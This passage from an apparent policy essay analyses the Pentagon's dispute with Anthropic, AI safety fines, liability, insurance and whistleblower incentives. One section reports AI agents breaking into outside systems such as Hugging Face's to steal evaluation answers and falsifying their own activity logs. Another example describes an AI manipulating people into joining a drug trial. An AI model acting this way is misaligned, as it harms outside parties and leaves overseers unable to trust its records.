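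In the second case, however, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the 2018 law on 25 September, by two votes to one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed a security risk. The judges noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. They also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because the company supported AI regulation. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes the majority's statement that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design.

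The two rulings concern different laws, and the courts may disagree about motive partly because they examined different measures. A dispute over contract terms can explain why the Pentagon would exclude Claude from defence work, but not why it would ban unrelated business, which looks much more like retaliation. The courts directly disagree, however, on whether Anthropic was a plausible saboteur, and Lin's account seems stronger because she examined in detail what the company could technically do.

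On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government had appealed against Lin's March injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the Washington court ruled. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's other business.

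### Whether refusing brought any benefit

Government lawyers pointed out that Anthropic's revenue and valuation had risen since the dispute began. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction had suspended most of the penalties by then. The growth is also poor evidence that customers rewarded the refusal, since Anthropic's preview of Mythos in the same period may have caused it.

The evidence of goodwill among people who work in AI is better. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case, and 38 employees of major AI companies did so in California. Industry associations, retired military officers and 149 former judges also supported Anthropic in Washington. The employees' briefs fit Amodei's claim that staff notice how companies behave, but signing a brief is much easier than changing jobs, and the briefs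 don't show that Anthropic gained any recruits.

Using the earlier figures, if Anthropic had lost only the contract, refusing would have paid for itself once goodwill brought in more than $200 million. If the full penalty had stood, goodwill would have had to bring in more than $2 billion. Anthropic may have been willing to accept a loss on principle, but a company concerned only with profit would refuse only if it expected unusually large gains from its other customers.

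### What rivals could learn

Lin's ruling gives some protection to a company that criticises the government, but it doesn't protect the company's sales. The September ruling is less protective. If a supplier becomes a security risk because it refuses an important term and can build restrictions into its model, the same reasoning could apply to any AI developer that negotiates over safety, since they all train their models to refuse some requests.

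A rival might conclude that it should accept the clause, or never announce limits that a large customer may later ask it to drop. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. In April, the appeals court refused to suspend the designation, describing the harm as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports. Anthropic's loss may have been contained, but the court overlooked how the designation could deter other suppliers from refusing the Pentagon's terms.

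The government kept talking to Anthropic, a supplier it had called a threat, because it wanted the company's new model, Mythos. This suggests that a company with an exceptional product has much more room to refuse than a smaller developer whose model is easy to replace.

### Procurement rules that would protect safety limits

Congress could amend both supply chain laws so that an openly stated contract term is not, by itself, evidence of a security risk. This would leave the Pentagon free to choose its suppliers but make it harder to punish the ones it rejects. Officials could still exclude a company if they had evidence of tampering. After the September ruling, this amendment is probably the most important change, because better procedures alone would not stop the Pentagon from treating a refusal as a threat.

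Procedural safeguards would still help. The Pentagon could give suppliers notice and a chance to reply before excluding them, except in an emergency. Anthropic could then have corrected the mistaken claim that it was able to shut Claude down during an operation, and the Pentagon would have had the correction before it acted. The official who assesses the risk should not also negotiate the price and terms. The Pentagon could also state the uses it requires when it first invites bids, so that a supplier could decline before building a business around a customer that might change the terms.

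Congress could also write limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons into law. An "all lawful uses" clause would then exclude whatever Congress had banned, whichever company won the contract, so no developer would lose business by insisting on those limits. This would answer the government's main objection, because elected representatives would have set the limits. But if Congress allowed both uses, a supplier's refusal might be the only restriction left.

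None of these rules would be easy to enforce. As Lin noted, the Pentagon could carry out Hegseth's ban without a formal order by quietly declining to give new contracts to companies that work with Anthropic. Those companies might never learn why they were turned down. Requiring officials to record their reasons for each award would make this easier to detect, though an official could still give a false reason.

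The government also has little to lose by breaking the rules. Lin set aside the unlawful measures and forbade agencies to repeat them, but that does not make up for customers who left in the meantime. After her ruling, Michael announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*, and this was true under the 2018 law. If suppliers could recover their losses from an unlawful exclusion, and the money came out of the responsible department's own budget, the department would have a financial reason to check its legal grounds first.

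## Fines for breaking AI safety laws

The Pentagon punished a developer for keeping its safety limits, but three recent laws fine developers that break theirs: SB 53 in California, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in New York, and the European Union's AI Act. The maximum fine for one of the largest AI companies is a few million dollars under either state law and more than a billion dollars under the European one.

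### What the laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A model trained with less is not covered, however capable it is. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the strictest duties. They must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and comply with it. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, for example through a cyberattack that no human supervised.

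When these companies release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessment. They must not make misleading statements to the public about catastrophic risks or about whether they follow their framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days.

New York copied most of this. The amended text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and requires their frameworks to describe "in detail" how they handle risks. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with a new state office before they develop or operate a frontier model in New York. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that this office can write further rules.

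The EU's AI Act requires companies that build the most powerful models to evaluate the dangers and limit them. Under *Article 101*, the European Commission can fine a company that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, gives misleading answers to a request for information, or refuses access to a model for evaluation. The company can respond before the Commission decides, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

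| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
| Who seeks or imposes fines | California's attorney general | New York's attorney general | European Commission |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
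| Equivalent in sales at $50 billion a year | About 10 minutes | About 10 minutes, then 32 minutes | About 11 days |

A fine of 3% of annual turnover equals about eleven days of sales for a company of any size. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, that is $1.5 billion. The exception is companies with turnover below €500 million, for which the €15 million minimum makes the fine larger relative to sales. The percentage applies to the previous year's turnover, so if a company's sales have tripled since then, the maximum fine equals less than four days of its current sales.

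Amendments to SB 53 cut California's maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York made the same cut for a first violation and reduced the maximum for later ones from $30 million to $3 million. Even $30 million would have been only about five hours of sales for the company in the example. Fines for several violations could add up to more, but neither law specifies how to count violations when a breach lasts for months.

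### What an early release is worth

Revenue is only a rough measure of what a company gains by breaking a safety law. A company that skips a safety test gains the extra sales that the new model brings, minus the cost of running it. Its total sales for that period overstate this gain, because most customers would have kept paying for the old model.

Suppose a new model raises the sales of a company with $50 billion in annual sales by 10 per cent, and skipping the test brings the release forward by four weeks. The company sells about $385 million more. If half of that goes on computing and other costs, it gains about $190 million. A $1 million fine can't deter this breach, even if detection is certain. A $1.5 billion fine deters it if the chance of paying is above about 13 per cent. But $1.5 billion is the maximum, and if the Commission imposed a tenth of it, the company would still gain about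 $40 million after paying.

The gain could also be much larger than the extra sales. At the rate in Gan's main scenario, a four-week lead would raise a lab's chance of winning the commercial prize by about 1.7 percentage points. If the prize is $100 billion, that increase is worth about $1.7 billion on average, which is more than the maximum European fine. A company that believes it is in such a race could therefore treat even that fine as an acceptable expense.

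### Costs beyond the fine

A regulator can hurt a company more by keeping its product off the market than by fining it. Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the Commission can fine a provider that refuses. If the company in the example made a fifth of its sales in Europe and had to withdraw its products there for two months, it would lose almost $1.7 billion in revenue. However, businesses and hospitals that relied on the model would lose access to it, so the Commission might hesitate to demand a withdrawal.

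New York bars a large developer from operating a frontier model there without filing the required disclosure, but the specific penalty for failing to file is only $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. That yearly total is less than four minutes of sales in the example, though a court could presumably order the company to stop.

Lawsuits under older laws may cost companies more than either state's AI fines. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and Altman, accusing the company of concealing serious risks of ChatGPT and suppressing internal warnings (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). PPC Land (2026) reports that the state wants damages, fines of up to $10,000 per violation, and disgorgement, or surrender, of profits from the alleged misconduct. Disgorgement is a promising deterrent because the amount grows with the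 gain from breaking the law. If a court counted each affected customer as a violation and imposed the maximum fine, the total would match SB 53's maximum at 100 customers and the $1.5 billion in the example at 150,000.

A small fine can also have large indirect effects. An official finding that a company broke its own safety framework would help anyone who later sued it and might worry business customers. These effects probably matter more to a large developer than the $1 million fine does, but they depend on someone investigating and publishing the result.

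### A complaint with no known outcome

In February 2026, weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. According to Fortune (2026), the group argued that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is", because the law lets a company choose its own safety plan and change it as needed. OpenAI said it believed it had complied.

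Only California's attorney general can sue under SB 53, and his office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No penalty or other outcome seems to have become public since, so other developers have not yet seen anyone penalized for a breach. The lack of a public outcome is weak evidence about whether OpenAI broke the law.

The attorney general, Rob Bonta, moved faster when the harm was visible. In January his office sent a cease-and-desist letter to Elon Musk's company xAI over sexualised images of adults, and possibly children, that its chatbot had produced. Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reports that he was also setting up an AI accountability programme, which could help the state detect less obvious breaches. But in August the chair of the state assembly's privacy committee, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, still thought it "unclear"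 whether any company was complying with SB 53.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The hardest test of these laws so far began in the summer of 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating attacked outside systems, including Hugging Face's, apparently to steal the answers to the evaluation. Anthropic later disclosed that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations.

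SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack. Jonathan Snow, a state emergency official, told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Most of the law's categories of critical safety incident involve death, injury or catastrophic damage. Before passing the bill, legislators narrowed some categories to cover only incidents that cause actual harm. The RAISE Act uses the same definition, so its 72-hour reporting deadline would not have applied to the attack even if the Act had been in force.

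One category requires no injury and covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The evaluation group METR found that OpenAI's agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs, which seems similar. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law excludes safety evaluations of the kind OpenAI was running. But the exclusion covers only evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI was testing hacking ability, not deception. The text is therefore open to argument, though the state's reading may still be right because officials would also have to show the higher catastrophic risk.

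Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. That bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have required yearly outside audits. Wiener has an interest in defending his bill, but OpenAI's leaders, who opposed it, now want SB 53 strengthened too.

A coalition of state attorneys general, who have broader powers, then demanded more information from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Bonta had opened an investigation by early September. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) notes that he had approved OpenAI's corporate restructuring in 2025 in return for binding security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model.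 That agreement may therefore give him a stronger basis for action than SB 53 does.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of September (Walker, 2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*). On 14 October it sent both companies demands for documents. Each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports*). OpenAI promised to "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). The marketing materials would let the FTC compare what the companies told customers about safety with what they did. The agency generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive practice, but it can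 seek an order that leads to fines if the company breaks it.

In Europe, both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the Commission's AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information in October. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers doubt whether the AI Act covers the incidents, because it exempts research. People familiar with the case think the Commission could instead treat the incidents as failures to assess risk during internal research. Formal investigations could open in December 2026 or be delayed until January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

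To impose a fine, the Commission would also have to show that a company acted at least negligently, and there is little public evidence on that. OpenAI let the research groups METR and Redwood Research examine the incident, but limited them to an 18-day period, although it had noticed irregular activity earlier, in May. The researchers also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. Only an authority that can demand internal documents is likely to find out what the company knew and when.

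By 6 December 2026, about five months after the disclosure, no authority seems to have fined OpenAI over the incident. The company has had to pay for lawyers and staff time, and Altman said the breach forced it to pause training. The pause, which no regulator had ordered, may well have harmed the company more than these expenses did.

### Concealment, small competitors and moving abroad

Large fines can encourage a company to hide a breach that only its own staff know about. Suppose a company that reports a breach is always fined $1 million. If it hides the breach and the state finds out, it pays another $1 million for failing to report. If the chance of detection is *q*, hiding the breach costs *q* × $2 million on average, so the company does better by hiding it when *q* is below 50 per cent. Raising both fines a thousandfold leaves this threshold unchanged, but when *q* is below it, hiding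 the breach saves the company a thousand times as much on average.

The threshold falls if the state is more lenient with companies that report their own breaches. If it halves their fine, reporting is cheaper than hiding the breach whenever the chance of detection is above 25 per cent. Neither state law promises such a discount, though both tie the fine to the severity of the violation. Protecting employees who report wrongdoing would raise the chance of detection.

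The present approach may already discourage disclosure. When KQED reported in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed such escapes, and they are the two companies the Commission plans to investigate. A rival that had a similar incident and kept quiet would have avoided this attention, perhaps without breaking any law. But silence would not necessarily have protected OpenAI, since Hugging Face detected and announced the attack before OpenAI traced it to its own tests. Low fines don't guarantee openness either. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to a May attack on a German website that had not been public.

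Another objection is that fines favour large companies. A flat $1 million fine equals ten minutes of sales for a company with annual revenue of $50 billion but more than 17 hours for one with $500 million. A fine set as a percentage of revenue avoids this problem. The states instead protect small competitors by fining only developers with revenue above $500 million. But a start-up with billions of dollars from investors and hardly any sales could train an extremely capable model, and although it would have to report incidents, the fines in SB 53 and the RAISE Act would not apply to it. A threshold that could be met by either revenue or spending would cover such a company.

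StateScoop reports that critics also warned SB 53 could push AI development out of California. Moving wouldn't help a company much if the law applies wherever its product is offered. The European Commission explains that the AI Act covers any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. The RAISE Act covers models that operate even partly in New York. To avoid these laws, a company would have to give up its customers in those places. If Europe supplied a fifth of its revenue, leaving would cost it far more each year than the maximum fine of 3 per cent. The critics' objection is stronger for research, which a company can move without losing customers. Stricter rules on internal testing would give it more reason to do so.

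### Fines that reward vague promises

SB 53 punishes a large developer for breaking its own framework but lets the developer decide most of what the framework requires. In its analysis of the July 2025 version, the California State Assembly noted that the bill set no particular standards for companies' safety plans. Two companies can therefore take the same precautions and face different legal risks if their frameworks differ.

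Suppose one developer promises not to release a dangerous model until outside experts have tested its safeguards for 30 days. If it releases the model after 20 days, anyone with the dates can prove a breach. Its rival promises only to apply "safeguards appropriate to the risk" and also releases after 20 days. The attorney general would have to prove that the rival's safeguards were inappropriate, which is much harder. The law therefore gives the first developer a reason to make its own safety framework equally vague, which can leave the framework with little effect.

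Current fines are too small to have much effect on how companies write their frameworks. If a precise promise has a 10 per cent chance of leading to a fine, perhaps through an honest mistake, a $1 million fine adds an expected cost of $100,000. A $1.5 billion fine adds $150 million, which would give lawyers a strong reason to remove every date and number from the framework. Raising SB 53's fines without setting minimum standards could therefore make companies promise less.

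Companies can also weaken a precise promise to avoid breaking it. If a developer materially changes its framework, SB 53 requires it to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This seems to allow a developer to change a rule, act against the old version and tell the public several weeks later. Under the ban on misleading statements, a company can't claim to follow a rule it has dropped, but it can still drop the rule.

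New York's requirement to describe safety measures "in detail" should help, especially if its new office uses its powers to demand more specific information. But a framework can describe a weak precaution in great detail. The AI Act goes further by making it a legal duty to assess and reduce risks, so a company can't escape that duty by writing less in its framework. However, the duty is also vague, and the Commission may have to spend years arguing over what it requires.

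A better rule would require a few minimum precautions, such as outside testing before release, and fine companies that omit them, whatever their frameworks promise. Companies could promise more than the minimum and face smaller penalties for honest mistakes in keeping those extra promises, but they would have to give notice before weakening them.

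## Liability, insurance and rewards for reporting

A fine works only if an official decides that a developer broke a rule. Courts, insurers and laws that reward people for reporting breaches can change a developer's incentives without anyone having to judge every model in advance. The 272 experts surveyed in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) held AI developers and governments most responsible for preventing harm from AI, but thought users and the public were most exposed to it. Liability, the duty to pay for harm one causes, shifts some of that exposure to developers.

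### Damages and the chance of escaping them

Suppose an accident causes $10 million of harm, but victims win only one case in five because they often can't prove what went wrong. If the court awards $10 million each time, the developer pays $2 million per accident on average, and won't spend more than that to prevent one. The court can correct this by dividing the harm by the chance of liability:

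damages = $10 million / 0.2 = $50 million

The developer then pays $10 million on average (0.2 × $50 million), which equals the harm. In American law, the first $10 million would be compensatory damages and the other $40 million punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue in *Punitive Damages* that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages only if the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. Otherwise the extra payment would discourage activities that are worth their risk.

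Damages set in this way match the harm done, whereas a fine that meets the compliance condition has to exceed the gain from breach. A developer that gains more from a breach than it harms others will break its promise and pay the damages. In the table of two developers, an expected penalty above 2 made keeping the promise the best choice, so liability would hold both to their promises only if the expected harm to outsiders from a breach exceeded 2.

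Polinsky and Shavell also warn that damages against a company often punish its shareholders and customers instead of the employees at fault. The loss that Boeing's managers risked, for example, fell almost entirely on other people.

### When the harm is larger than the company

A company can't pay more than it has. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that someone with $30,000 in assets will treat an accident that creates a $100,000 liability exactly like one that creates a $30,000 liability.

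The same holds for a developer that has $30 billion in assets and could cause $100 billion of harm. Suppose a precaution costs $500 million and lowers the chance of an accident that large from 2 to 1 per cent. It prevents $1 billion of expected harm, so it is worth taking. But it reduces the developer's expected liability by only 1 per cent of $30 billion, or $300 million. Multiplying the damages doesn't help, because the developer couldn't pay the larger sum either.

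Shavell found that this problem is less severe under a negligence rule, which makes a company pay only if it failed to take proper care, than under strict liability, which makes it pay for any harm it causes. Without the precaution, the developer in the example expects to lose 2 per cent of $30 billion, or $600 million. Under a negligence rule, it can avoid that loss by spending $500 million on the precaution. Under strict liability, it would spend $500 million and still expect to lose $300 million, for a total of $800 million, so it does better by taking no precaution. But the negligence rule has this advantage only if the court knows which precaution was necessary.

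It is unclear how many AI companies are judgment-proof in this sense. Trout (2025) concluded in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could survive a liability of $20 billion but that many start-ups could not. Trout doubts that being judgment-proof is the main problem, and asks whether Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash. They probably would not if they believe they are in a race for a far larger prize. Trout chose $20 billion because it is about the most that commercial insurers could cover, but a catastrophe could cost many times as much and bankrupt even the largest developers.

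### Charging for near misses

The law professor Gabriel Weil wants developers to pay for such catastrophes before they happen. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes adding punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller harm that points to a much larger risk. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the example of a system running a drug trial that can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into joining. Some suffer terrible side effects and sue. The developer would have to compensate them and also pay for the risk it took by releasing a system that deceives people to reach its goals.

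The charge needed depends on how many near misses there are for each catastrophe. If a catastrophe would do $10 trillion of harm and developers expect 1,000 near misses for each catastrophe, a charge of $10 billion per near miss covers the full risk. If they expect only 10, the charge would have to be $1 trillion, which the developer would again be unable to pay. Weil accepts that punitive damages are unlikely to prevent the most extreme risks if near misses are that rare, and suggests that governments might then have to approve models before release.

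American courts would have to change the law considerably to do this. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of the proposal, notes that punitive damages now require malice or recklessness, and that no court has based them on harm that never happened. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), by Trout, adds that such damages might violate the constitutional right to due process. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional. The one-in-five case above needs only four times the compensation, but a $10 billion charge for a $10 million injury would be a thousand times.

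A court would also have to estimate the size of a risk that nobody has measured. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, for instance, it would have had to decide how often such behaviour leads to a catastrophe. Developers might also respond by preventing embarrassing small accidents without reducing the large risk. Weil acknowledges this danger, and would base punitive damages on how much the precautions that prevent the small harm also reduce the large risk.

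### Proof, causation and delay

Even ordinary damages are hard to win. Under negligence law, victims have to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented their injury, and deciding not to build the system doesn't count as one. Weil thinks a developer that ran all the standard tests would probably escape liability even if its engineers knew that people could get around the safeguards. He therefore favours strict liability, which already applies to people who use dynamite or keep tigers.

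Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness, but victims still have to trace the harm to a particular system. That is feasible when an AI agent empties a bank account, but much harder when thousands of systems together spread false information. If one developer's release leads a rival to rush out an unsafe model, people harmed by that model also can't plausibly sue the first developer, even though its release increased the danger.

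Lawsuits are also slow. A jury was still awarding damages for the second 737 MAX crash more than seven years after it happened. A developer that expects to win or lose the AI race within three years may care little about a judgment that comes in seven years. Courts also can't announce their rules in advance, though a legislature could.

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see liability mainly as a "gap-filler" until regulators have proper rules. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) replies that liability directly addresses the main problem, that developers create risks for other people. His argument is more convincing for frequent, traceable accidents than for catastrophes, where charging developers depends on near misses that may never happen.

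### How premiums could reward safety

An insurer that would have to pay for an accident has a reason to look for danger beforehand. Suppose a developer pays $200 million a year for $2 billion of cover, and the insurer offers a 25% discount if outside experts test each model. The developer would save $50 million on that year's premium whether or not an accident happened, so the discount could influence even executives who underestimate the risk.

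Insurance can also make companies less careful (moral hazard). Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, finds that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe a company's precautions and to weaken it when they can't. Making insurance voluntary doesn't solve this, because judgment-proof companies have little reason to buy it. In Shavell's earlier example, seven-tenths of the premium for full cover would pay for losses the buyer couldn't have paid itself.

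Insurers' inspections would also raise the chance of detection. If a regulator finds 20 per cent of breaches and an insurer independently finds 40 per cent, together they find 1 − 0.8 × 0.6, or 52 per cent. With a penalty of 4, the expected penalty in the two-developer table rises from 0.8 to about 2.1, just enough to make both developers keep their promises. But the insurer would have to report the breaches it found, or impose a similar penalty itself by cancelling cover.

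### What nuclear insurance shows

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires owners of American nuclear power plants to insure against harm to the public and limits what they have to pay. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, each site now carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of every reactor in the country contribute. The Congressional Research Service (2025) puts the maximum contribution at $158 million for each of 95 reactors, for a total of $15.5 billion including the site's private insurance. A possible 5 per cent surcharge would raise the total above $16 billion.

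One operator's accident can therefore cost all the others money, so they have a reason to watch each other. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes a case in which a utility ignored warnings and the industry's own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, took them to the utility's board and the federal regulator. The utility's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. The insurers also employ nuclear engineers, who inspect the plants and can add surcharges to the premium.

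The insurers also seem to have judged the danger well. A 1981 study of their premiums implied that they expected one serious accident in every 400 years of reactor operation, while a government-commissioned report had estimated one in 20,000. Later accident records were closer to the insurers' estimate. The insurers may have had the benefit of hindsight, though, because the study came two years after the Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania.

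Nuclear plants were also under strict federal regulation, so it is hard to say how much of their safety record is due to insurance. No accident has tested the shared layer. After Three Mile Island, insurers paid about $71 million in liability claims and legal costs, all of it from the first layer, according to ProgramBusiness' *III Insurance for Nuclear Accidents*. In 2016, the Japanese government expected the Fukushima disaster to cost about $190 billion, including the clean-up of the plant. A disaster of that size would cost many times more than the whole American pool could cover. Weil argues that a cap on liability makes sense for compensating victims but not for preventing catastrophes. Trout replies that companies can't pay more than they own anyway, and that a cap well above that amount would keep premiums affordable without making developers much less careful.

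### A mutual insurer owned by developers

Trout's 2025 article proposes a similar system for AI. The few frontier developers would each have to carry at least $2 billion of insurance for specific catastrophes, including attacks with biological weapons and failures of critical infrastructure. They could not insure themselves through a subsidiary, since that would leave the risk within the company. Ideally they would form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If they refused, the government could force insurance companies to provide the cover jointly at a higher price.

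A mutual insurer owned by the developers would have access to their engineers, who understand the technology better than any outside insurer. It would also gain from safety research that no single member wants to pay for, and its members would have a financial reason to object to each other's shortcuts.

But a handful of developers is a much smaller pool than 95 reactors. To raise $15 billion after an accident, five companies would have to contribute $3 billion each. The members would also set their own safety standards, and might agree on standards that are easy to meet. To inspect each other, they would have to share sensitive information, which competition law may restrict. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he may gain from a mandate, though the company did not fund the research.

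Pricing is the most serious difficulty. Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor, and Josephine Wolff, a professor of cybersecurity policy, point out that cyber insurers have struggled to tell careful customers from careless ones, and they expect AI insurers to have the same problem. Trout concedes much of this but notes that insurers can require specific precautions even when they can't price them, as cyber insurers did with stronger login checks. Even crude premiums based on a company's size could discourage it from releasing too much too quickly.

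Insurance discounts for testing would have to be large to matter in a race. At the rate in Gan's scenario, releasing a model four weeks early was worth about $1.7 billion on average if the prize was $100 billion. A $50 million discount would not outweigh that. If the law banned uninsured releases, an insurer's refusal to cover an untested model could outweigh it, because every rival would face the same delay.

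### What insurers cover now

Insurers are moving to exclude AI risk from their coverage. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that let general business liability policies exclude injury and damage arising from generative AI. Insurance Journal reported in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) that interest in the clauses had grown by July. State regulators have approved more than 80 per cent of requests to exclude AI, according to the trade article *Who's left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?* (LaPorte, 2026).

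Many businesses still have some cover. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) notes that cyber or property insurance may pay when an AI failure interrupts a business, and courts tend to read ambiguous policies in the customer's favour. A few specialists also see an opportunity. Testudo, a start-up that S&P Global interviewed, plans to sell AI cover. But existing policies offer little protection against catastrophes, because they almost always exclude war-like acts and failures of critical infrastructure, and their limits are far too low.

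An insurance exclusion gives a solvent company more reason to be careful, since it has to pay for its own accidents. But the exclusion also means that no insurer will inspect the company's models or reward it for making them safer.

### When silence paid

Employees usually know about a breach long before an insurer or regulator does. Until 2024, OpenAI's employees had a strong reason to keep quiet, because those who left had to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed this in Vox in May that year. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, refused to sign, although by his account the shares made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth.

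Altman said he was embarrassed and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares. The company removed the clause and released most former employees from it. In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, that other OpenAI agreements had made staff give up any reward for reporting to regulators. OpenAI answered that its policies protected employees' right to report.

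The two-developer table shows why such agreements matter. Suppose the penalty for a breach is 4, a regulator finds 20 per cent of breaches without help, and ten employees know about each one. If they decide independently, the chance that it comes to light rises quickly with each employee's willingness to report:

| Chance that each employee reports | Chance of detection | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
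| 0% | 20% | 0.8 |
| 1% | 28% | 1.1 |
| 5% | 52% | 2.1 |
| 10% | 72% | 2.9 |

In the first row both developers break their promises, and in the second only one does. At 5 per cent and above, both do best by keeping their promises. An agreement that frightens most employees into silence can therefore make an otherwise effective penalty fail. In practice, colleagues influence each other, so the effect could be smaller or larger.

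### Protection and rewards for whistleblowers

California's SB 53 bans developers from punishing certain employees who report a serious danger of catastrophe, even if the company has broken no law, which matters because many dangerous decisions about AI are legal. The ban covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so it may not protect an engineer on another team or a contractor. Large developers must also set up an anonymous internal channel for these reports.

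A pending federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover contractors and employees in any role. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties, and the House has a companion bill. An employee fired for reporting could get the job back, along with double the lost pay. These remedies may not be enough for someone whose career depends on a few closely connected companies.

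The SEC goes further and pays whistleblowers. If a tip leads to sanctions of more than $1 million, the whistleblower gets 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected. By September 2024 the SEC had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people, including $279 million to one person. The accounting researchers Philip Berger and Heemin Lee estimated that the scheme reduced accounting fraud by 12 to 22 per cent among companies not already subject to such rewards. The scheme also attracts many useless reports. Two people submitted more than half of the roughly 25,000 tips in the 2024 financial year.

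The same formula would give employees little incentive to report under SB 53. The maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, which would not exceed the SEC's threshold for an award. Even without that threshold, a 30 per cent award would be only $300,000. An employee with several million dollars in shares would lose money by reporting if the company retaliated or its value fell. A $1.5 billion European fine would bring an award of $150 million to $450 million. Rewards therefore work best alongside large fines, but they could also tempt an employee to delay reporting while a breach grows. The SEC limits this temptation because it can reduce an award for unreasonable delay.

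### Leniency for the first to confess

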